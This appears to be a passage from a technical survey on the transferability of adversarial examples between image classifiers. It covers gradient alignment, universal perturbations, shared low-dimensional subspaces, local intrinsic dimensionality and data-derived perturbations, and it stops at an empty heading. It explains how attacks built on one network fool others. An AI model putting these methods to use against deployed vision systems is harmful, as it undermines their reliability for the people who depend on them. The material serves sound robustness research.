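All the optimised examples fooled their source network, so the first two rows are transfer rates in the strict sense. Few of the small changes transferred, but most of the large ones did. Noise of the same size also caused a fair number of errors, so some of the errors in the second and third rows are due to the size of the change alone.

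Targeted examples, however, rarely transferred. With changes of about 23 in size, the source network gave the attacker's chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it only 0% to 4% of the time. Increasing the size to about 31 made almost no difference.

### Why a small cosine can be enough

Let g_s and g_t be the source's and the target's gradients at the image, and θ the angle between them. A step of length ε along the source's gradient is r = εg_s/‖g_s‖. To a linear approximation, it raises the target's loss by

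$$g_t\cdot r = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

A step of length ε·cos θ along the target's own gradient would raise the loss by the same amount. So if the target's boundary lies at a distance d_t along its own gradient, the example transfers when

$$\varepsilon\cos\theta \ge d_t$$

The rest of the step runs parallel to the target's boundary, so it doesn't change the distance to it. The target's boundary is therefore d_t/cos θ away along the *source's* gradient. For the two-pixel models, whose gradient alignment is 0.96, this distance is 0.04/0.96 ≈ 0.042, which matches the value found earlier.

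The required cosine therefore depends on the distance to the boundary relative to the length of the step. For a digit network with its boundary at a distance of 1.64 and an attack of length 5, the cosine must be at least 0.33. The small gap between the digit networks suggests that their cosine is much higher. If both networks were linear and their boundaries were equally far away, a gap of 0.32 would mean a cosine of about 0.84.

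The ImageNet attack is much longer. Its images have 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so a root-mean-square change of 23 levels out of 255 has an ℓ2 length of about 35 when each value runs from 0 to 1. With a cosine of 0.02, this step moves the image 35 × 0.02 = 0.70 along the target's gradient. It will fool the target if the target's boundary is within 0.70, even though the step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A digit attack of length 5 with the same cosine would move the image only 0.10, far short of 1.64.

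The small changes in the first row of the table have ℓ2 lengths of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 and always fooled the ImageNet network they were made for, so the boundary must be nearer than that. But Liu and colleagues did not look for the smallest change that works, so their experiment doesn't settle whether a change of length 0.70 would be enough.

Two "almost orthogonal" directions can still be related. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. An average cosine of 0.02 over 100 photographs is about eight times that size and consistently positive.

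### What the straight-line picture misses

The derivation shows that nearly perpendicular gradients are compatible with transfer, but it does not fully explain transfer. Liu and colleagues also took a plane of images through one photograph of an anemone fish and outlined the region that each of the five networks labelled correctly. One axis of the plane followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The five outlines lay close together, even along VGG-16's gradient. If the networks were linear and equally far from their own boundaries, and the other four networks' gradients had a cosine of 0.02 with VGG-16's, their outlines would be about fifty times as far out as VGG-16's in that direction.

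The likely reason is that the gradient changes along the path, and the large attacks go well beyond the start of the path, which is all that the gradient at the photograph describes. Liu and colleagues found another sign of this when they moved against VGG-16's gradient. In a linear model, this would have made the correct classification more secure, but the networks misclassified the image after a much shorter distance than along the random direction.

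VGG-16's map also had a small patch of errors inside the region it otherwise got right, and the other networks' maps did not. An attack that ends in this patch fools only VGG-16, while a longer one can reach the errors beyond the outline, which all five networks share. This would explain why small changes rarely transferred and large ones usually did, though the evidence is one plane through one photograph. It also suggests that both sides of the earlier argument were partly right, since small pockets of errors exist but the errors that transfer lie mostly in the broad regions further out.

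Holes also complicate the distance measurements. Along VGG-16's gradient at another photograph, ResNet-152 misclassified the image in four separate intervals and classified it correctly between them. The minimum distance is only the distance to the start of the first interval, so two networks could have almost the same minimum distance and still give different labels to an image slightly further along.

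### Does alignment predict transfer?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same expression for the target's loss in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested its implications. In a white-box attack, which is built on the target itself, the gradient alignment cos θ is 1. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer, and one can compute it without running any attack.

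The researchers tested this on MNIST images of 8s and 9s, with ten models: weakly and strongly regularised versions of two kinds of support vector machine, logistic regression, ridge regression (another linear method) and a small neural network. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training. The source and target models trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. For each pair, the researchers computed the average alignment on unmodified test images, then divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack, both at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The correlation between alignment and this ratio was statistically significant, and an experiment on DREBIN gave a similar result.

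The effect depends on ‖g_t‖, the size of the target's gradient, as well as on alignment. Strong regularisation makes this gradient smaller, so strongly regularised models were harder to fool than weakly regularised models of the same kind. They were also better *sources*, on average. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to how much a model's loss varies when one retrains it on a different sample of data. An attack on a model with an irregular loss can settle on a peak that exists only in that model, like the hole in VGG-16's map. Attacks from strongly regularised sources transferred about as well when the sources were trained on a fifth of the data.

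The linear approximation should work best on two-class problems with mostly simple models. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet results, alignment leaves much of the transfer unexplained. Examples built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but those built on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. Alignment can't account for the difference because it is the same in both directions, a cosine of 0.01. ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 had the highest alignment of any pair, with a cosine of 0.04, yet examples built on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-101 87% of the time, slightly less often than they fooled GoogLeNet.

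### Does retraining give the same regions?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision regions instead of distances along a line. They recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on the plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points at which two networks predict the same class, averaged over 500 such planes.

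Two ResNet-18s that differed only in their training run agreed at about 84% of points when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser. Agreement was 81% for VGG and 75% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was 67% for MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers to mix information within and between patches. Accuracy doesn't fully explain these differences, because MLP-Mixer's regions were less reproducible than the vision transformer's even though it classified 82% of test images correctly and the vision transformer only 75%.

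Convolutional networks with different designs had very similar decision regions. The regions of vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed clearly from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. All five of Liu and colleagues' networks were convolutional, so their boundaries may have matched more closely than those of a more varied group would.

Among convolutional networks, wider ones agreed more. So did networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The method raised ResNet-18's score to 87%. The least reproducible networks were those just large enough to fit a training set in which 20% of the labels were wrong. Their decision regions broke into many small fragments that differed between runs. Somepalli and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains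 one network on another's outputs, usually made the two networks' regions more similar than ordinary training from the same initial weights did.

The score is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. The planes run between ordinary photographs, so the score is closest to Tramèr and colleagues' measurement in the legitimate direction. Two CIFAR-10 photographs are usually much further apart than an adversarial example is from its original. Two networks could therefore agree on most of such a plane even if their boundaries were further apart than the largest change an attack is allowed to make. They could also disagree on much of the plane and still share the errors close to each photograph.

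Somepalli and colleagues also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives nearly the same output on almost all images of uniformly random pixels. Tramèr and colleagues' random lines end at such images, so many of the lines may have ended in the same class. If so, the measurements in the random direction covered less variety than a reader might expect from the word "random".

### Do fooled models make the same mistake?

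Two networks can place the boundary of the correct class in the same spot and still give different wrong labels beyond it. Liu and colleagues checked this with untargeted adversarial examples built on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time, depending on the pair. Labels picked uniformly at random from the 999 wrong ones would match 0.1% of the time. Some wrong labels were especially common, most of all "jigsaw puzzle", but accounting for the most common ones raises the agreement expected by chance only to about 2%.

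Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) studied this distinction in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three smaller datasets with ten classes each. They separated "same mistakes", where the target model predicts the same wrong class as the source model, from "different mistakes", where it predicts another wrong class. They reported that same mistakes were the most common outcome, but different mistakes made up a non-trivial share. The researchers attribute the different mistakes to "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but mean nothing to people. Two models can respond to the same pattern but associate it with different classes.

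The class on the other side of a boundary can also vary between training runs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten random seeds, with a two-dimensional internal representation that could be plotted. Automobiles were next to trucks, and cats next to dogs, in all ten networks. Airplanes were next to birds in only five, and in four of the others frogs lay between them. These classes are neighbours in the network's representation, not in the space of images, and two dimensions limit how many neighbours each class can have. A larger representation might let each class border more of the others.

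The same differences may explain why targeted examples transferred so badly on ImageNet. On the plane through the anemone fish image, the outline of the correct region matched across networks, but further out the networks assigned different labels, even among the ResNets. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane. An untargeted attack only has to leave the correct region, but a targeted one has to reach a particular region beyond it, whose location varies much more between networks.

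These regions can still overlap. When Liu and colleagues built each targeted example on four of the networks at once, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of these examples, depending on which network was left out. The changes were larger, about 30 levels, but when attacks of that size were built on a single network, other networks had given the chosen label no more than 5% of the time. On a plane through the same photograph, the network left out also had a region with the chosen label, much smaller than those of the other four but with almost the same centre. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that targeted examples built on just one network can also make other networks give the chosen label, if the first network has had slight training against adversarial examples.

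## Do the perturbations of many models lie in one low-dimensional subspace?

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the standard deviation is about 0.018. About 95% of random pairs therefore have a cosine between −0.036 and 0.036, which is the chance level for comparing the perturbations of two CIFAR-10 networks.

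A low average cosine doesn't rule out a common subspace. Suppose the perturbations of many networks all lay within the same 50 dimensions but pointed in random directions there. Their cosines would still average zero, because positive and negative values would cancel, but their spread would rise from 0.018 to 1/√50, or about 0.14.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a better test for a subspace. It subtracts the average from a set of vectors, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. If a few of these directions, or components, account for nearly all the variance, the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

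### One image and 24 networks

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) used both measures on attacks from many networks. They were developing a defence against attacks built on public models, and they suspected that the attacks had a low-dimensional structure because training a model against four of them protected it against most of the others.

They collected 24 networks for CIFAR-10. Twelve were standard models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Four were trained against ℓ∞ adversarial examples, four against ℓ2 ones, and four to cope with ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur. The researchers attacked each network with 11 gradient-based algorithms. Some add momentum, some randomly transform the image during the attack, and one targets a network's internal features. This produced 263 perturbations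 of each image, one fewer than 24 × 11, because one algorithm did not suit one of the corruption-trained networks.

The cosine between two perturbations, averaged over all the test images, was 0.04 among the standard models, 0.23 in the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 in the ℓ2 group. It was 0.17 between a perturbation from the ℓ∞ group and one from the ℓ2 group.

An average cosine of 0.04 over so many images is too high to be chance, but it may not come from similarity between networks. The averages appear to include pairs of attacks on the same network, which make up about 8% of the pairs in a group of 12 networks with 11 attacks each. If those pairs had an average cosine of 0.5, the group average would be about 0.04 even if the perturbations of different networks were perpendicular.

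In a group of four networks, about 23% of the pairs come from the same network, which inflates the figures 0.23 and 0.24 more. The 0.17 is better evidence because every pair in that comparison comes from two different networks. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups each contain a network of the same design from the same project, so a shared recipe may explain some of the similarity. Even so, 0.17 is more than nine times the standard deviation for random directions. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples clearly have related perturbations, but the evidence for standard networks is much weaker.

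Sitawarin and colleagues then applied PCA to the perturbations of three randomly chosen images. The first component explained about 20% of the variance in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and corruption groups. About 15 components explained 90% in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups. The standard models' perturbations were the most spread out.

Three images are a small sample, and the component counts are hard to compare because the groups differ in size. The four robust models, with 11 attacks each, give 44 perturbations, which can't span more than 44 dimensions. If all 44 were perpendicular and equally long, 39 components would explain 90% of the variance. Under the same assumption, the 132 perturbations from the standard models would need 118 components. The standard models would therefore have a higher count even if their perturbations were no more varied than those of the robust models.

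Fifteen is well below 39, so the perturbations of the robust models concentrate in fewer dimensions than they could. But this could be because the attack algorithms are similar. If the 11 attacks on each network varied in about four dimensions, four networks with nothing in common would also need roughly 15 components, so the count doesn't show whether the networks share a subspace.

PCA also leaves out part of what the networks share, because it subtracts the average perturbation before it looks for components. When many vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of 0.24, at least 24% of their total squared length lies along their average direction. The count of 15 therefore excludes the direction that the robust models' perturbations most clearly share.

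### One perturbation for most images

All 264 perturbations started from the same image, so they can't show whether the directions stay the same from one image to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, took up that half of the problem. They looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most photographs. It has to satisfy two conditions, where f is the network and ξ the perturbation budget:

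$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\left[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v to an image already changes the network's answer, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it finds the smallest extra step that would move the image across the decision boundary and adds that step to v. Whenever v exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest allowed perturbation. It repeats the pass until v fools a large enough share of the images.

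The researchers used this method to compute a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks from 10,000 training images, then tested the perturbations on 50,000 other images. Each perturbation could change a colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255, and fooled the network it was made for on 78% to 94% of the new images. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the new images.

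They also tried each perturbation on the other five networks:

| Perturbation computed on | Fools that network | Fools the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

So one fixed pattern can fool several networks on a large share of images. The highest figures come from similar pairs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The percentages count every change of label on every image, so they are not strictly transfer rates. They also need to be compared with the effect of random noise, which fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images when its ℓ2 length was 2,000. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 10 levels is nearly twice as long. Noise of that size would probably fool CaffeNet somewhat more often, but there is no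 measured figure to compare with the table.

In a two-class linear model, no single direction can fool the model on every image, because a step that turns class A into class B moves images of B further from the boundary. With a thousand classes, however, a long enough step towards one label fools the network on every image that doesn't already have that label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found something close to this in GoogLeNet, where a universal perturbation pushed most classes of image towards a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. The labels emerged from the search without the algorithm selecting them.

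There is also more than one such direction. The researchers got a different perturbation each time they shuffled the images and reran the algorithm on GoogLeNet. No two of the five perturbations they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.1. The chance level for images of this size is about 0.0026, so the perturbations may have been related, but they were far from identical.

Training a network against some of these directions left it vulnerable to others. The researchers took ten universal perturbations, added one of them to each of about half of VGG-F's training images, and trained the network for five more passes through the data. A newly computed universal perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of training with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%.

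### A hundred dimensions of CaffeNet

To test for a subspace directly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation r(x) for each of many images. It meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled these perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\lVert r(x_1)\rVert_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\lVert r(x_n)\rVert_2}\right]$$

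The singular values of this matrix measure how much of the columns' length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, as in PCA but without subtracting the average. In a two-class linear model, every column lies along the same line, so only one singular value is above zero. The singular values fall slowly when the columns are random, but they fell quickly for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network.

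The researchers then kept the 100 strongest directions, out of about 150,000 dimensions, and chose a random perturbation of length 2,000 from the subspace they span. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for a random perturbation from the whole space. The universal perturbation, which the algorithm had optimised, fooled it on 85% at the same length.

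A rough calculation with flat boundaries suggests that 38% is close to what one should expect if the subspace contained the boundary's orientation almost completely. Figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the boundary at a distance of about 52 from most images, so a perturbation of length 2,000 needs a cosine of only 0.026 with r(x) to reach it. If r(x) lay wholly within the 100 dimensions, its cosine with a random direction there would have a standard deviation of 0.1 and would exceed 0.026 about 40% of the time. If only a tenth of r(x)'s squared length lay within them, the cosine would exceed 0.026 about 21% of the time. This is only a plausibility check, because the images are not all equally far from the boundary, but it supports the claim that these 100 dimensions capture much of CaffeNet's boundary near ordinary photographs.

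A follow-up, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), instead explains the perturbations by the curvature of the decision boundary. If the boundary bends towards the image, a step that starts out parallel to it eventually crosses it, and so does a step in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that deep networks have a low-dimensional subspace in which the boundary bends this way around most images, and that universal perturbations are in effect random vectors from that subspace. Cross-sections of the boundaries of CaffeNet on ImageNet and LeNet on CIFAR-10 supported this. Both boundaries were strongly curved along the universal perturbations, although the algorithm that found the perturbations was not designed to favour curvature.

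The two explanations predict different results. If the boundaries are flat, a perturbation and its reverse should fool a network on mostly different images. If the boundaries bend around the image, the two should fool it on many of the same ones. Either explanation could account for the 38% figure.

Other work finds structure common to many images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its internal features with respect to each pixel, to find the perturbation that changes those features the most over a batch of images. This produces fairly good universal perturbations from relatively few images. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable* reports that perturbations cluster by the original image's class, and that under some assumptions flat boundaries can almost separate these clusters.

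A roughly linear network would also have one small subspace that serves many images. In a linear classifier with ten classes, the directions that turn one class into another all lie in the same nine-dimensional subspace, whatever the image. Finding such a subspace is therefore not surprising in itself, and it doesn't imply that a second network uses the same one. The CaffeNet experiment covers only one network. The evidence for sharing between networks comes from the universal perturbations that also fooled other networks, but each of these is a single direction rather than a whole subspace.

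Training against adversarial examples seems to weaken the low-dimensional structure. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computed the singular values of a matrix of perturbations from many images. The singular values fell quickly for a standard model but more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST model, which suggests that the adversarially trained model's perturbations don't fit into a low-dimensional subspace.

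This can be consistent with Sitawarin and colleagues' result, in which robust models' perturbations were the most alike, because the CIFAR-10 comparison was between different networks on the same image, while the MNIST comparison was across images for a single network. Both results would follow if a robust model's perturbations depended more on the image and less on the particular network. For example, turning one handwritten 4 into a 9 takes different strokes than turning another 4 into a 9, but the perturbations for several robust networks could contain the same strokes for any given 4.

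### Learning a set of common directions

A universal perturbation uses one direction for every image, and an ordinary attack computes a new one each time. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, propose a compromise called LIMANS. It writes the perturbation for an image x as a mixture of M directions that are the same for all images:

$$r(x) = c_1(x)\,d_1 + c_2(x)\,d_2 + \cdots + c_M(x)\,d_M$$

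Only the coefficients c change from image to image. With M = 1, the attack can do little more than scale a universal perturbation. With as many independent directions as the image has colour values, it can produce any perturbation. Patracone and colleagues developed two algorithms that learn the directions and the attacks together, using stochastic gradient steps on small batches of images. Once the directions are fixed, attacking a new image only requires choosing M coefficients.

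Patracone and colleagues were motivated by a trade-off. Attacks tailored to one image succeed against their source network but often fail to transfer, while universal perturbations succeed less often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report that mixtures of learned directions succeed with high probability and transfer well. One plausible reason is that an attack limited to a few directions has less freedom to exploit irregularities in the source network, such as the small patch of errors in VGG-16's map of the anemone fish. That would make the restriction useful to an attacker, but it wouldn't mean that most adversarial perturbations lie in the learned subspace.

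Liu and Canu (2025) make a stronger claim in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*. From experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they conclude that the space of all images contains an adversarial space, and that the space learned on one network is "model-agnostic", meaning that it also works on other networks. Their method also combines learned directions, but then applies a non-linear projection to the result. It learns the directions with a greedy algorithm, which builds a solution in steps and takes the best available option at each one.

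Because of the projection, the final perturbations need not lie in the subspace spanned by the learned directions. Suppose there is only one learned direction, (3, 1), and the projection clips each entry to an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The combination (0.15, 0.05) lies on the line through (3, 1), but clipping turns it into (0.05, 0.05), which doesn't. A few learned directions can therefore produce final perturbations that span many more dimensions. To find out how many dimensions the attacks occupy, one would have to measure them after the projection.

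Liu and Canu also report that the space learned on a standard model is a subset of the one learned on a robust model. This fits with the singular values falling more slowly for the robust MNIST model, since a larger space should need more directions. It would also explain why examples built on one kind of model could fool the other, although sharing a space doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Random subspaces contain adversarial examples too

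If an attack succeeds when restricted to a few hundred dimensions, those dimensions aren't necessarily special, because a random choice might have worked as well. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how well a random choice works.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Each image had its own random subspace V, spanned either by a random subset of the pixel values or by random perpendicular vectors, and projected gradient descent ran only within V. The ImageNet experiment used 10,000 images and was repeated for different perturbation budgets and dimensions of V.

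The attacks remained effective in surprisingly small subspaces. Success fell markedly only when the attacker could use less than about 10% of the dimensions. The curves of success against budget for different numbers of dimensions almost coincided once the researchers replaced the budget ε by

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim \mathcal X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here dim 𝒳 is the number of dimensions of the whole image, and p specifies the norm that limits the attack. For an ℓ2 budget, q is 2, so ε is multiplied by the square root of the fraction. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so ε is multiplied by the fraction itself.

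A linear model explains the formula. The best direction in a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space typically has a cosine of about √(k/d) with the gradient, so the boundary is about √(d/k) times as far away for an attacker confined to that subspace. With an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker who can change only a random tenth of the pixels can lower the score about a tenth as much as one who can change them all.

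In the two-pixel source model, an attacker who can change both pixels reaches the boundary after 0.04. With only the second pixel, the distance is 0.05, and with only the first it is 0.067. For larger models, the formula gives the budget needed to keep the success rate constant:

| Share of dimensions available | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 3.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 10× | 100× |
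| 0.1% | 32× | 1,000× |

Godfrey and colleagues found that the relationship was less reliable for ℓ1 budgets, and they did not test subspaces that an attacker had chosen deliberately. Their results are still a baseline for judging claims about special subspaces. A black-box attacker who tries only a few hundred directions stays within a subspace of a few hundred dimensions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* notes that such attackers often succeed with surprisingly few queries. The linear argument explains how this can happen without any special subspace.

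For CaffeNet, the boundary is at a distance of about 52 for most images. Restricting the search to 100 random dimensions out of 150,528 would increase that distance by a factor of 39, to about 2,000, which is the length of the perturbations used in the experiment. So even a random 100-dimensional subspace should contain a perturbation that reaches the boundary at roughly that length for a typical image, if an attacker can choose the best one for each image.

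Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied a random vector from their subspace, rather than the best one, to every image. It fooled CaffeNet almost four times as often as a random vector from the whole space. A randomly chosen subspace wouldn't give that advantage, because a random vector from it is equivalent to a random vector from the whole space. Their 100 dimensions therefore seem to be special, at least for CaffeNet.

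LIMANS and Liu and Canu's method choose the mixture of directions separately for each image, so the learned directions would have to beat the same number of random directions when the attacker is free to choose the best mixture in both cases. To support the claim that networks share the subspace, the comparison has to use a second network that was not used to learn the directions. An attack can succeed on that network simply because the perturbation is large, and the random directions would show how often that happens.

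### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other work suggests that adversarial perturbations can point in many independent directions. If natural images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, perturbations can leave the surface in all the remaining dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues cite two studies which found that adversarial perturbations tend to be perpendicular to such a surface. The space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, so a 50-dimensional surface would leave 3,022 for perturbations.

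*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses "subspace" in a related but looser sense, for the region around an adversarial example. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates a region's dimension from how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

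$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimate is high when most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. Such distances are typical of spaces with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

The researchers computed LID from a network's activations, not from the pixels. In one comparison, they took 100 normal images each from MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They made a noisy version of each image, and an adversarial version using Opt, an attack that searches for a perturbation by optimisation. The adversarial images had significantly higher LID than the normal or noisy ones. For SVHN, the normal and noisy images had almost indistinguishable scores, so an arbitrary change to an image doesn't raise LID in the same way.

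LID describes the surroundings of a point inside one network, so high LID in two networks isn't evidence that they share a subspace. LID could be high in both even if their perturbations have nothing in common. This comparison also measured LID in the networks' last layers, which have one value for each of the ten digits, so it can't show how many of an image's 784 or 3,072 input dimensions an attack can use.

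Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised a more direct objection in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, LID's ability to identify adversarial examples depended heavily on how confident the attack made the network in its wrong answer. LID also failed to characterise adversarial examples generated on a different network, which are the ones that matter for transfer.

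## Does the overlap come from the training data?

Networks built for the same task usually learn from the same kind of data, so the data are an obvious possible cause of the overlap. If a pattern separates two classes but a small perturbation can reverse it, every network that relies on the pattern will be vulnerable to the same perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with a perturbation computed from the data alone.

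### Shifting images along the difference between class averages

The researchers averaged the MNIST images of 3s and, separately, those of 7s. They then moved every 3 a distance of 4 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and moved every 7 the same distance the opposite way. A faint trace of the other digit appeared in some images, but people could still read them easily. The researchers gave the shifted images to four models, including a quadratic one, which adds up weighted products of pairs of pixels.

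| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images | Alignment Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

After the shift, three of the models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The convolutional network did best, but it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

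The method also worked beyond this pair of digits. With all ten digits and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, shifting images towards the mean of another class reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On the DREBIN malware data, changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

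These models therefore share at least one adversarial direction for many inputs, and anyone with the data can find it without a model. Showing that they share at least one direction is weaker than showing that they share 25, but two models whose gradients both lay close to the common direction would also share most of the cone around it.

### When must the shift fool a model?

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the shift must work under a certain condition. Their result applies to any two-class model of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where the sign of f gives the predicted class and y is the correct class, +1 or −1. The function φ turns an image into features, which are the pixels themselves for a linear model and the outputs of the last hidden layer for a neural network.

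Let δ be half the difference between the two class averages in pixel space, and δ_φ half the difference between the average features of the two classes. The alignment Δ in the table is the cosine between w and δ_φ. Shifting an image by r = −εyδ/‖δ‖ changes its features by

$$\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)=\alpha\,\delta_\phi+\beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

where δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. So α measures how far the features move along the line between the class averages, and β how far they move sideways. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper assumes that Δ is much larger than the model's error rate. The shift then fools the model on at least some inputs if

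$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha]\;\ge\;1+\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|$$

The shift has to move the features, on average, at least half the distance between the class averages, plus a little more in case the sideways movement helps the model.

The proof contains a mistake in this extra allowance, which depends on how much of w can point sideways. The appendix puts the limit at 1 − Δ for vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the limit is √(1 − Δ²). The unit vector (0.6, 0.8), for example, has a component of 0.6 along one axis and 0.8 along the other, not 0.4. At Δ = 0.55, the correct limit is 0.84 instead of 0.45, and the condition becomes

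$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha]\;\ge\;1+\frac{\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|$$

This version has a short proof if the two classes are equally common. The product y·f(x) is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and its average over both classes is w·δ_φ because b cancels. Under the corrected condition, the shift lowers that average to zero or below, so y·f(x) must be zero or below for some inputs. Those inputs are on the decision boundary or past it.

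The correction raises the factor on E|β| from 0.82 to 1.52 for the linear model, from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model and from 0.47 to 1.08 for the fully connected network. The change makes no difference for the linear model because its features are the pixels, so β is zero and the condition only requires a step at least half as long as the distance between the average images.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the quadratic model and the fully connected network met the original condition. They don't give α and β, so readers can't check whether these models also meet the corrected condition. The correction doesn't affect the measured accuracies, but it casts doubt on the broader claim that *any* accurate linear and quadratic classifiers for 3s and 7s must share adversarial examples. Even with the original factor, that claim needs a lower limit on Δ, because the allowance grows without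 bound as Δ approaches zero.

### The same data without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples.

On ordinary 3s and 7s, over 60% of gradient-based examples with a budget of 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then allowed pixels to take negative values and added a signal to two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Their product identifies the digit perfectly, but neither pixel alone gives any information about it. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, and no weighted sum of the two pixels can use it to separate the digits.

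The linear model did not use the signal and still classified by the digit's shape, so ordinary gradient-based examples still fooled it. The quadratic model relied on the product, and reversing the product's sign fooled it. (The paper describes this attack as flipping the sign of "the two center pixels", but flipping both would leave the product unchanged, so the attack presumably flips only one.) Neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations.

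So shared training data don't guarantee shared adversarial examples, because the models also have to learn the same patterns from the data. The XOR signal is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset contains a similar signal.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

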